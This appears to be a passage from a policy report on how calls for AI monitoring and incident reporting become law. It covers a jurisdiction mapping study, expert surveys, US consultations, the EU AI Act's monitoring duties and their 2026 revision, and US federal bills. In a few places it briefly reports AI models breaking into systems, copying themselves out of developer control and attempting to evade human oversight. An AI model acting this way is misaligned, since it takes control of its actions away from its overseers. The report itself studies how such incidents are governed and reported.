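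Schwab and colleagues apply a test much like the five-part one to incident reporting. They look for a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence, but not for anyone who checks whether incidents went unreported. Of the 27 reporting provisions they found, 19 state no consequence for failing to report. Only three have both a deadline and a consequence. Two are EU law, and the third is a Brazilian rule under which courts must report adverse events involving generative AI within 72 hours or face corrective measures. Outside the EU, no provider in the sample has a binding duty to report serious incidents, and no jurisdiction has a binding duty to report near misses.

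South Korea is the only country in the sample with its own binding law for developers of general-purpose models, but that law sets up no channel for reporting serious incidents. The financial regulator has one instead. Under its voluntary guidelines, financial companies should immediately report any AI incident that could escalate into a risk to the whole system. The guidelines set no specific deadline or penalty, and they don't cover the company that made the model.

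India deliberately left penalties out of incident reporting. Its national guidelines describe an incident database to which people can report without threat of punishment, and a committee of its central bank recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach" so that banks would report incidents. Such a scheme scores lower on the five-part test because it lacks a consequence, but it might still bring in more reports than a fine would.

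The 22 per cent could understate or overstate real obligation. A Japanese expert told the team that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and a bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores the central bank's guidance risks its licence, but neither kind of guidance counts as binding. The figure could also be too high, because all twelve of the UK's binding provisions come from two statutes on online safety and crime, and none imposes a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model.

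The sample has larger limits. It leaves out the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, and so misses California's 15-day reporting rule. It also leaves out company promises and defence. Schwab and colleagues chose the jurisdictions partly for the languages the team could read, and they warn against generalising from those jurisdictions. They also based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, which made the EU likely to score well.

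### The choice of denominator

People who say that calls for monitoring rarely become requirements seldom say what they are dividing by. The same dataset gives very different answers:

| What one counts, using the figures of Schwab and colleagues | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictions with at least one binding provision of their own | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| Provisions in binding law | 85 of 382 | 22% |
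| Laws and policy documents that are binding | 20 of 101 | 20% |
| Reporting provisions with a deadline and a consequence | 3 of 27 | 11% |
| Evaluation provisions that bind a model's developer | 2 of 136 | 1.5% |

All five counts are reasonable, but none uses the number of calls for monitoring as its denominator. A long government strategy can add ten non-binding provisions to the total, while a short law can add a single binding one. If 84 organisations call for monitoring and a legislature responds with one law that satisfies them all, every call has succeeded, although only one of the 85 documents is binding.

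The success rate also depends on which texts count as calls. Of the guidelines that Jobin and colleagues collected, 24 addressed the issuer's own members or staff. A company that tells its engineers to act responsibly is not asking for a statute, so it would be unfair to count its guidelines as failures. Counting only texts that ask a legislature for a binding duty would leave far fewer calls and probably a higher success rate.

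The share of calls that have become requirements also depends on how long ago the calls were made. Suppose every call has a 5 per cent chance each year of becoming a requirement. About 10 per cent would have become requirements after two years, 40 per cent after ten, and 60 per cent after eighteen, which is how long the human rights covenant took. When Jobin and colleagues closed their search in April 2019, 88 per cent of their documents were less than two and a half years old. A check that spring would have found few requirements, whatever the long-run odds. A steady flow of new calls also keeps the share low, because most calls are always recent. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, so they record how long they followed each patient and treat the survivors' later outcomes as unknown.

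The counts are good evidence that, in these twenty jurisdictions in July 2026, few binding duties applied to developers of general-purpose models, and even fewer were complete. They don't support the broader claim that calls for monitoring rarely become law, because none of them tracks individual calls from when they were made until a legislature acted on them or dropped them. A study that did so would have to list the calls made in a given year, including those since forgotten, and decide in advance what would count as a response to each.

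Schwab and colleagues propose to repeat their mapping after twelve months, which should show what became of four bills that were in committee in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria. The researchers would then be following a cohort of bills, though a very small one, and two Chilean experts they consulted already expect their country's bill to go no further in its present form.

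## What expert surveys and public comments ask for, and whether rules follow

A survey can ask about one measure at a time, whereas a signed declaration shows only that its signatories could accept the whole text. In April and May 2023, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI asked experts about fifty measures for "AGI labs", their term for companies trying to build AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* that 51 of the 92 people they invited replied. About half of the 51 worked at AGI labs, and most of the others came from universities, think tanks and non-profit organisations.

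On average, 85.2 per cent agreed with each measure. The figures for monitoring and related measures vary more:

| What AGI labs should do | Agree | Strongly agree |
|---|---|---|
| Closely monitor deployed systems, their uses and their impact on society | 98.0% | 78.4% |
| Commission third-party audits before deploying powerful models | 98.0% | 84.3% |
| Report accidents and near misses to appropriate state actors and other labs | 96.1% | 76.5% |
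| Register large training runs with an appropriate state actor | 78.4% | 37.3% |
| Notify appropriate state actors before deploying powerful models | 72.5% | 25.5% |
| Notify other labs before deploying powerful models | 42.1% | 10.5% |

The statement on monitoring specifies who must act and on what, but no recipient, deadline or inspector. Support was lower for two of the three statements with a government recipient, but not for the one on incident reporting, so the mention of a government can't be the whole explanation. Timing may matter more, because a company that reports an accident has already released its model, whereas advance notice gives a government the chance to object. Even so, only five of the 51 respondents disagreed with notifying a government before deployment. Among the rest, most of those who didn't strongly agree said they agreed "somewhat".

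Company employees supported the list as a whole more strongly than academics did, but were less supportive of notifying governments before deployment. On a scale from −2 to 2, employees rated this practice 0.55 on average, compared with 1.45 among academics. With so few respondents, that difference isn't statistically significant.

The audit statement implies that the company pays, since it would "commission" the audit. Nearly everyone still agreed, though employees wouldn't personally pay for their employer's audit. None of the fifty statements mentions a fine or an inspector who could impose one, so the survey can't show whether a penalty would reduce support. A researcher could test this by showing a random half of the respondents the original statement and the other half a version with a fine.

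Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording raised agreement. They see this as an advantage because others can work out the details of measures that already have broad support. Participants at a workshop they held during the survey listed some of the details that would cause trouble. For example, a company's records of known risks could become evidence against it in a lawsuit. The team chose whom to invite and thinks it probably favoured experts it knew, so the 98 per cent figure reflects the views of specialists in AI safety and governance, not those of AI researchers in general.

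The public's answers also depend on the question. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) cites a poll of 24,000 people in 21 countries. When pollsters asked who should regulate AI, people preferred the companies that develop it. But when asked whether they trusted technology companies to regulate themselves, only 21 per cent said yes. Supporters and opponents of self-regulation could therefore both quote the results accurately. These results date from 2023, and opinion may have changed a good deal since.

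### Two requests for comment in the United States

People who respond to a government consultation can say exactly what they want instead of choosing from a survey's fixed answers. A US agency that plans to issue a binding rule generally has to publish a draft, invite comments and consider them before it issues the final version, a procedure called notice and comment. An agency can also make an open request for ideas without a draft. The two best-known American consultations on AI were open requests, so commenters had no proposed requirement to tighten or weaken.

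The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, issued the earlier request for comment in April 2023. It asked how to hold the makers and users of AI accountable, including what evaluations they should carry out before and after deployment and whether the government should require audits or licences. The NTIA received more than 1,440 comments, about 1,250 of them from individuals and 175 from organisations, and an NTIA employee read each one, according to the agency's March 2024 report (Goodman, 2024). The *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* lists independent evaluation and a larger federal role among the areas of significant agreement.

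The report makes eight recommendations, all addressed to the federal government. The one closest to a monitoring duty is that federal agencies should "require as needed" independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk AI. For some systems, Goodman writes, these should happen both before release and on an ongoing basis. A company could not tell whether it would face an inspection, because an agency would first have to decide which systems are high-risk and when inspections are needed. Some agencies already had the authority to require these checks, and others would have needed new powers. Another recommendation mentions a national registry of AI incidents, but only as something the government "could" take on.

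Even the NTIA's call for independent audits of AI systems drew an objection about who would bear the cost. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation argued that American businesses should be hiring AI engineers, not "more auditors and lawyers", and that voluntary frameworks adapt faster.

The second request came in February 2025, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked what the new administration should put in its AI Action Plan. It received 10,068 responses by mid-March. Three groups analysed them, each with a different filter. The think tank IFP selected the 721 submissions it judged most likely to contain substantive ideas, all from organisations, and used AI to extract their recommendations. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About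 AI?* (2025) counts 4,784 recommendations, of which 605, about one in eight, concerned evidence of AI's risks. This category includes required testing, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. Frontier developers tended to avoid the subject. Individuals sent 93 per cent of all responses. Most of these were very short, and about 95 per cent concerned AI and copyright.

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of the responses closely for *The People Have Spoken* and had a language model classify all of them. Several of the 45 take positions like those of the invented signatories. Anthropic wrote that the government should require developers to test for critical national security risks if there is evidence that AI systems pose them. IBM wanted voluntary assessments of high-risk systems instead of mandatory third-party audits. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights asked for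 bias audits that a court could enforce, while venture capital firms warned that compulsory assessments would hurt start-ups.

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. *AI in every home*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, compares the plan with the 755 comments from organisations. The plan includes the support they wanted for AI education, data centres and cooperation between government and business. It leaves out copyright, a federal privacy law and guardrails on high-risk uses, which were among their most common priorities. Since the administration already favoured data centres, the overlap doesn't show that the comments changed anyone's mind.

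On monitoring, the plan recommends guidelines for how federal agencies evaluate their own AI, work on new measurements and better responses to cyber incidents, according to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. It also has officials working with frontier developers on national security evaluations. But the plan has no force of law, and AGORA classifies it as applying mainly to the government, so it gave companies no duty to monitor anything. Alongside it, President Trump signed three executive orders that did bind federal agencies, on "woke AI" in government, permits for data centres and exports of American AI. In this consultation, the number of people who raised an issue was a poor guide to whether the government acted on it. According to IAPP, nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented had raised copyright, while only a few organisations had made "woke AI" a priority.

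### Smaller consultations, and a memo to New York

Other consultations also show little sign that governments used what they heard. Aaronson and Moreno looked at three: a later NTIA request on models that anyone can download, which drew 326 comments; an Australian one from 2023, with 510; and a Colombian one, with 73. They found no constructive dialogue in any of them, and officials did not appear responsive to the few people who took part. This is limited evidence that the comments were ignored, because officials can act on a comment without telling anyone. But it does mean that commenters couldn't find out whether their comments had any effect.

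California received fewer comments but handled them better. An expert group shared a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that March and received just over 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from universities, business and civil society. The final report summarises the feedback and explains how the group incorporated it. It probably helped that commenters had a draft to criticise, but this process also produced a report rather than a rule.

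*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) summarises a memo that the two researchers wrote for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab and sent to New York in October 2026. The memo offers suggestions a drafter could use in response to the state's RAISE Act, which covers developers of models that take a great deal of money and computing power to train. Matias and Zhang want the reporting requirement to depend on how autonomously a system acts, where people use it and what tools it controls, because a computing threshold can't account for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). They also want the duty to extend along the supply chain to those who deploy models, because the developer of a freely downloadable model can't see what happens on other people's machines. Earlier in 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto had shown that such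 models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

Matias and Zhang also point out that the act gives some companies a reason not to report, and they propose infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper. They ask for common standards on what counts as an incident, since none exist. But if the duty also covers deployers, the state will have many more companies to inspect and probably more opponents. The memo's proposals would fill gaps in the law, but the law would lose one of the eight candidate features, a small number of regulated parties. Two months later, it is too early to judge whether the memo has had any effect.

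### Whether comments change binding rules

Political scientists have mostly studied how comments influence rules that an agency has already drafted. Early studies found little evidence that business had disproportionate influence, according to a review of the field in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026). But Yackee and Yackee (2006) compared almost 1,700 comments with the final versions of more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and found that only business commenters influenced the rules' content. Business had more influence when it supplied a larger share of the comments.

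*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) covers 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. Language models split the rules into provisions and the comments into claims, then matched them. When an agency modified a provision, it directly adopted the wording of 10.8 per cent of the comments matched to that provision. For provisions the agency added after publishing its draft, the figure was 26 per cent. Human reviewers confirmed about 80 per cent of a sample of these cases.

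These percentages leave out the provisions that agencies didn't change. In the 6,954 cases with both a draft and a final text, Spangher and colleagues' counts imply that agencies kept 49 per cent of the draft provisions unchanged, dropped 43 per cent and modified 8 per cent. Failed requests to change the provisions that were kept therefore don't lower the 10.8 per cent. Matching words also can't prove influence, since the agency may have had the same idea. Still, the figure for added provisions suggests that comments can lead an agency to add something it hadn't proposed, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a monitoring duty.

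An agency's official answer to a public comment is a poor sign that the comment changed the rule. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When an agency cited a comment, about two-thirds of the time it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments to build a record that will stand up in court. They often cite comments from well-resourced groups whose advice they then reject.

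### Whether detailed comments do better

In a survey of 115 former regulators at the US Environmental Protection Agency, which Tran and colleagues also cite, respondents valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Courts give agencies another reason to take such comments seriously. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* describes a study by Wagner, Barnes and Peters of ninety rules on toxic substances. The agency had to respond to detailed comments to satisfy reviewing courts, and regulated firms wrote the vast majority of those comments.

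The same firms dominated the informal meetings with officials. If their comments succeeded, the reason could have been the detail in the comments, the meetings, or the money behind both. A fairer test would compare similar organisations commenting on the same draft, some asking for better monitoring and others supplying a clause to require it, to see whose comments changed the text. Spangher and colleagues have the data for something like this, but they measured how often agencies took up wording, not whether specific comments did better than general ones.

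Submitting large numbers of comments seems to achieve little. One 2017 proceeding on internet regulation drew 25 million comments, many of them copies of a template, and accounts for more than half of the comments that Spangher and colleagues collected. Tran and colleagues report earlier research finding that mass comment campaigns have little measurable effect on final rules. Support from legislators and other organisations may matter more. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* finds that coalitions succeed more often when they mobilise more members of Congress, though legislators side disproportionately with coalitions led by business. Maraam Dwidar's research, discussed in the Niskanen Center's *How bureaucrats make good policy*, suggests that agencies respond especially to coalitions of different kinds of organisation. A bank and an AI safety group that jointly proposed a reporting rule might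 therefore do better than either would alone.

Businesses cite less evidence in their comments on AI policy than universities, civil society, trade associations and government bodies do. Tran and colleagues analysed 2,664 substantial comments from 40 federal consultations on AI and found that, at equal length, comments from these four groups contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research about eight times as often as businesses did. More citations may not bring more influence, because AI companies also have lobbyists, press coverage and invitations to testify before Congress. The study did not measure what agencies did with the evidence, and it excluded consultations that led to no government response.

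This research can't show whether comments persuade an agency to start writing a rule, because studies of influence on rules begin once a draft exists. Most calls for AI monitoring come before there is a draft, and many go to an office that couldn't issue the rule. IFP found that Action Plan recommendations directed at a particular part of government named NIST more often than any other specific office. NIST writes voluntary guidance on AI risk, which it can't impose on companies. Some organisations suggested turning NIST into an independent regulator, according to IAPP, but NIST was losing staff and money over the same period.

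## How the European Union wrote a monitoring duty and then revised it

The European Commission proposes nearly all EU laws, so, unlike NIST, it could ask experts for advice and then draft a statute itself. One monitoring clause went from advice to law between 2019 and 2024, and the EU has since rewritten part of it.

The advice came from 52 experts whom the Commission appointed in 2018. In their ethics guidelines of April 2019, they warned that AI systems people socialise with could weaken social skills and harm wellbeing, and that the effects "must therefore be carefully monitored and considered". This wording doesn't specify who should do the monitoring. The guidelines also include a checklist with questions for organisations, such as whether they can measure how often a system makes inaccurate predictions, but no organisation had to answer them.

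The Commission's proposal for an AI Act, published on 21 April 2021, required providers of high-risk AI systems to "establish and document a post-market monitoring system". A provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. High-risk systems included software that ranks job applicants and AI inside medical devices, and providers had to monitor them for as long as they were in use. Each provider needed a monitoring plan. The Commission would issue a template for the plan and a list of its required contents in an implementing act, a binding rule that the Commission makes under powers from a statute. The proposal set no date for the implementing act.

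Parliament and the member states negotiated for three years and left most of the clause unchanged. They replaced the proposal's data "provided by users" with data that "may be provided by deployers", meaning the organisations that use a system. They also exempted sensitive police data and added an analysis, "where relevant", of how a system interacts with other AI systems. The final EU AI Act gave the Commission a deadline of 2 February 2026 for the template.

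Lawmakers made bigger changes to the duty to report serious incidents. The proposal allowed 15 days to report an incident. The final clause, officially reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 73*, keeps that as the general limit but allows only ten days after a death and two days after a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

| Part of the test | Guidelines (2019) | Proposal (2021) | Act (2024) | Act as revised (2026) |
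|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Nobody named | The provider | The provider | The provider |
| On what and when | AI that people socialise with; no date | High-risk systems, throughout their lifetime | The same, from August 2026 or August 2027 | The same, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| What they must do | Monitor "carefully" | Collect and analyse performance data; binding template, no date | The same; binding template due February 2026 | The same; voluntary template due September 2027 |
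| Who receives the result, by when | Nobody named | National authorities, for serious incidents, within 15 days | The same, within 15, 10 or 2 days | The same, but the EU's AI Office receives some reports |
| Who checks, with what consequence | Nobody named | National authorities, with fines | National authorities, with fines | National authorities or the AI Office, with fines |

### What product-safety law supplied

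The Commission's drafters supplied most of the missing answers in a single step, between 2019 and 2021, because they could take them from the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices. That regulation already required manufacturers to gather data "actively and systematically" throughout a device's lifetime. Their monitoring system had to be proportionate to the risk, and their monitoring plan had to be part of the device's technical documentation. The AI Act repeats these requirements, along with the 15-, ten- and two-day limits for reporting incidents.

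Under product-safety law, a product can't go on sale unless a manufacturer is responsible for it. The AI Act calls this company the provider. The manufacturer must also keep a technical file showing how the product meets the rules, so the Act's drafters had a place to put the monitoring plan. Every member state has market surveillance authorities, which can demand that file, test products and take them off the market. A company that already monitors a medical device can add the AI Act's elements to its existing plan instead of writing another.

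The comparison with ordinary products has limits because some AI systems continue to "learn" after they go on sale, as the recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX* mentions. Providers of these systems need to know more than whether the product still works as it did before sale.

The drafters also left out two useful parts of the medical-device regulation. One is an annex that lists what a monitoring plan must cover, including complaints, minor incidents and thresholds for reassessing risk. The other is a requirement that makers of all but the lowest-risk devices write periodic safety reports. In the AI Act, the template was supposed to specify what a plan must cover, and nothing replaced the periodic reports. A provider's findings can therefore stay in its own files unless an authority asks for them or a serious incident occurs.

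The gap weakens the reporting duty too, because the 15-day period starts only when the provider or deployer becomes aware of an incident. A binding template could have set the minimum that the company had to look for.

### The missing template

The Commission never issued the binding template. In November 2025, less than three months before the deadline, it proposed giving up its power to issue one. That proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends several others. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of slides for national officials, describes the plan at that stage, which was to offer guidance on what providers should do without imposing a template. The February deadline passed while Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, were considering the proposal.

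The European Union adopted the Omnibus that summer as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It drops the list of elements that every monitoring plan had to include and instead requires the Commission to adopt "guidance, including a template" by 2 September 2027. The word "voluntary" appears only in a recital, one of the numbered explanations before the articles. A provider will not break the law merely because its plan omits something in the guidance, but an authority could still find that its monitoring falls short of the general duty.

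The new timetable also gives companies less notice, because the deadline now falls three months before the first high-risk rules apply instead of six.

The Commission was also late with its guidance on incident reports. The Act required the guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published a draft eight weeks later, in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the guidance as a draft after the Omnibus took effect.

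### Which duties apply now

Providers of high-risk systems do not currently have to monitor them or report incidents under Articles 72 and 73, even though both articles are formally in force. Published summaries conflict because a duty can formally take effect before anyone has to comply with it. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists both articles as applicable from 2 August 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the same date for incident reports.

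As these sources say, the monitoring and reporting articles formally kept their start date, because they are in Chapter IX of the Act and the Omnibus postponed three sections of Chapter III. But both articles apply to high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems is in the postponed part. The European Commission told national officials that duties in this position "do not yet have practical effect" because nobody is subject to them. It was discussing its own proposal and used the right to an explanation, rather than monitoring, as its example. Parliament and the Council postponed the same three sections, so the reasoning also applies to the final law.

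Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* has the original wording for AI inside products such as medical devices and toys, under which the classification of these systems "and the corresponding obligations" would apply from August 2027. The Omnibus replaced that phrase. As a result, the monitoring duty for these products formally began a year before that date, but in practice it will begin a year after it.

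| Duty or document | Original date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and incident reports for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | No practical effect until 2 December 2027 |
| The same for AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | No practical effect until 2 August 2028 |
| Template for the monitoring plan | 2 February 2026 | Voluntary, due 2 September 2027 |
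| Incident reports for the riskiest general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Applies |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Apply |

Even after the new dates, the Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the rules begin. A company that first sells a program for ranking job applicants on 1 December 2027, one day before the deadline, could still sell identical copies to private employers in 2035 without having to monitor any of them. A competitor that starts selling two days later must monitor from the first sale. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Software companies redesign their products often, so the exemption may not last long for most of them, but it gives them a reason to release early and describe later changes as minor.

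### The reasons for the delay, and the reply

In the recitals, the European Union blames late technical standards and late national preparations for a compliance burden "heavier than expected", and concludes that keeping the original dates would have risked a significant rise in costs. National preparations were certainly late. Only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their authorities by June 2026, according to the trade publication Forkast. Industry had asked for more time on similar grounds. In *AI omnibus* (2026), the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE called for a pause because of "missing standards and guidance".

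Unfinished standards are a better reason to postpone the monitoring duty than to drop the binding template. Article 72 requires providers to check whether a system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, which is hard without an agreed way to measure it. But the Commission could have written a template without a standards body. It also reminded national officials that the standards are voluntary and that companies can comply without them.

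The Commission gave a different reason, flexibility, for changing the template. Its slides mention a "strong call by stakeholders" for more flexibility, and the recital adds that providers will be able to tailor monitoring to their organisation. A hospital supplier and a bank need different plans. Still, a small company might save money by filling in a fixed form instead of paying a lawyer to design a plan, and an inspector can compare plans more easily if they have the same headings. A voluntary template still gives small companies that option, but how much it helps inspectors depends on how many companies use it.

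Critics mainly objected to how the Commission made the changes. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, accused it of "watering down" existing standards in the name of simplification. The Commission had called the changes technical and decided that they needed no impact assessment. AK Europa disagreed, arguing that omnibus laws were meant for minor amendments. It was criticising the whole digital package, but the objection fits the template well, because the slides cite what stakeholders wanted and don't estimate what the binding version would have cost or prevented.

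Wilson's theory of client politics would predict this sort of revision, but it explains only part of the Omnibus, which also made enforcement stronger and more precise. A company, or group of companies, that makes both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it will usually report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. The office can enter business premises, copy records and order access to a system. It can fine a provider for breaking any applicable provision of the Act, and add daily penalties if the provider refuses an inspection.

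The Commission had planned to leave the details of how it would use such powers to a later implementing act. Parliament and the Council wrote many of those details into the law itself, and restored a template and a deadline for the monitoring guidance. The office will thus have precisely defined powers to enforce a monitoring duty that remains vague. The Commission estimated that the new work would take 53 full-time staff, compared with 117 if the member states did it separately.

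### The duty on general-purpose models

The AI Act puts separate duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models, assess and reduce their risks, and secure them against theft. Providers must also "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" serious incidents to the AI Office.

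Article 55 specifies who has the duty, what triggers it and who receives the reports, but not how to look for incidents or how many days count as undue delay. The Act left those details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies, researchers and civil society. The Commission published the code in July 2025.

Its chapter on safety and security commits signatories to monitor their models after release. They can collect users' feedback, offer anonymous reporting channels or pay people who find faults, and they are to give independent evaluators free access to suitable versions of their models. For incidents, the code has a timetable:

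| What happened | First report due after the company becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Three of the four limits match those for medical devices. The five-day limit is new, and it also covers a model that copies itself out of its developer's control. After the first report, the company sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident.

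By August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the code of practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign the code at all. A company that refuses is still bound by Article 55 and has to show in some other way that it complies.

The code is hard to place on the five-part test. It is not binding, and according to the recitals to the Omnibus, following it does not create a presumption that a company has obeyed the law. But the Commission assessed the code as adequate, and signatories can rely on it to show compliance. For them, it therefore works much like official guidance and fills most of the gaps in Article 55. For companies that have not signed it, the only deadline is still "without undue delay."

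The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. They include evaluations, restrictions on access, and fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that by November the office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and that OpenAI had notified it of a break-in by OpenAI's models.

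Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as saying in September that the AI Act was "fully enforced". That was a fair description of the powers over general-purpose models, but not of the whole Act, because the monitoring duty for high-risk systems did not yet apply to anyone. Legal powers also don't guarantee the capacity to use them. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

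### Why one part ran closer to schedule

The rules for general-purpose models kept closer to their timetable. The code appeared about ten weeks after its deadline of 2 May 2025. The duties began on 2 August 2025 as planned, but ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that the article on fines for these providers did not apply until a year later. Until then, nobody could penalise a provider for ignoring the duties. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

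Part of the explanation is that much less had to be ready. A few companies train models above the threshold, and one office supervises them, whereas high-risk systems come from companies in many industries. The rules for those systems depended on 27 governments and on European standards bodies that work by consensus. The leading developers had also promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, so the experts who drafted the code could build on existing documents.

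Weak opposition is a less convincing explanation. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies asked the Commission to pause both the high-risk rules and those for general-purpose models for two years, but only the high-risk rules were delayed. A shocking event doesn't explain the difference either, because Parliament and the Council had approved the Omnibus by the end of June 2026, before the summer's break-ins by AI models became public.

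The two parts of the Act also had different defaults. If the code of practice was late or inadequate, the Commission could write common rules for general-purpose models itself, so companies that disliked the draft code had a reason to help finish it. The default for the high-risk rules looked stricter: they would apply in August 2026 whether or not the standards were ready. In Fearon's model, a default that would hurt the parties should make delay less attractive, but only if they expect it to take effect. From November 2025, companies knew that the Commission itself wanted to postpone the high-risk rules. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those rules would have started.

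## How United States monitoring proposals became law, lapsed or were vetoed

President Trump ended the first federal duty to report on large AI models on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. He could do this by executive order because an earlier president had created the duty that way, whereas the European Union needed eight months and a new law to postpone its monitoring duties. The duties American developers now face come from states, first California and soon New York and Illinois.

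### Federal measures since 2023

At the White House in July 2023, seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised to test new models before release, share information about risks with governments and make it easier for outsiders to report faults. The promises specified which companies were responsible and roughly which models were covered, namely those more powerful than any then available. The companies kept their promises unevenly, and no law penalised a company for breaking them.

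Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, made part of this compulsory. A company that trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the results of safety tests and the security of the model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how it behaves). Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents demand information from industry for national defence. The Commerce Department was supposed to define which models counted, but the 10^26 threshold applied until it did, so a delay there couldn't postpone the reporting requirement.

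In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports routine. Every quarter, companies would have had to declare any training run above the threshold that was under way or planned within six months, and then answer the department's questions within 30 days. The 1950 act already allowed inspections and criminal penalties, so the finished rule would have settled all five questions in the test, though mainly for training and safety tests and not for what models did after release. The rule was still a proposal when Trump revoked Biden's order, and the department never finished it.

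A finished rule would have been harder to remove, because an agency normally has to go through notice and comment again to repeal one. It might still have lost its effect within months, since Congress can cancel recent rules by a simple majority in each house if the president agrees, and a new administration can choose not to enforce a rule while it prepares the repeal.

| Federal measure | Duty-holder | Trigger | Could it outlast a president? |
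|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (July 2023) | Seven named companies | A model more powerful than any then available | It had no legal force to lose |
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Companies that train the largest models | 10^26 operations | No |
| Proposed Commerce rule (September 2024) | The same | The same, reported quarterly | Probably for some months, if finished |
| House reporting bill (June 2026) | Developers the Commerce Secretary designates | A listed incident or capability | Yes, if enacted |

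The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Moran introduced, would require a developer to tell the Secretary of Commerce within seven days about any listed event it knew of or reasonably believed had happened. The list includes a model's attempts to evade human oversight, credible attempts to steal its weights, and new capabilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks or weapons. The duty would apply even if nobody had been hurt. The bill's near-miss clause would cover cases where luck prevented harm, but not cases where the developer's own safeguards did.

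The Secretary could inspect records, issue subpoenas and fine a developer up to $2 million, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. In return, nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that sent it, except to enforce the reporting duty. This protection would ease the fear of lawsuits that came up at the 2023 workshop on safety practices.

The bill's weak point is that it doesn't specify who must report. It gives the Secretary 180 days to decide which developers and models it covers, and unlike Biden's order, it sets no interim threshold. If the Secretary missed the deadline, nobody would have to report anything. PolicySoup's *H.R. 9477 (119th)* (2026) lists the bill as referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

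Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated a broader draft that June, the Great American AI Act. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, developers would have to report incidents to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation within 15 days. The draft's transparency and audit duties would end after three years unless Congress renewed them, so opponents could end them just by blocking renewal. Obernolte introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the new bill cuts the reporting deadline to 72 hours. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee too.

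### California's first bill and its second

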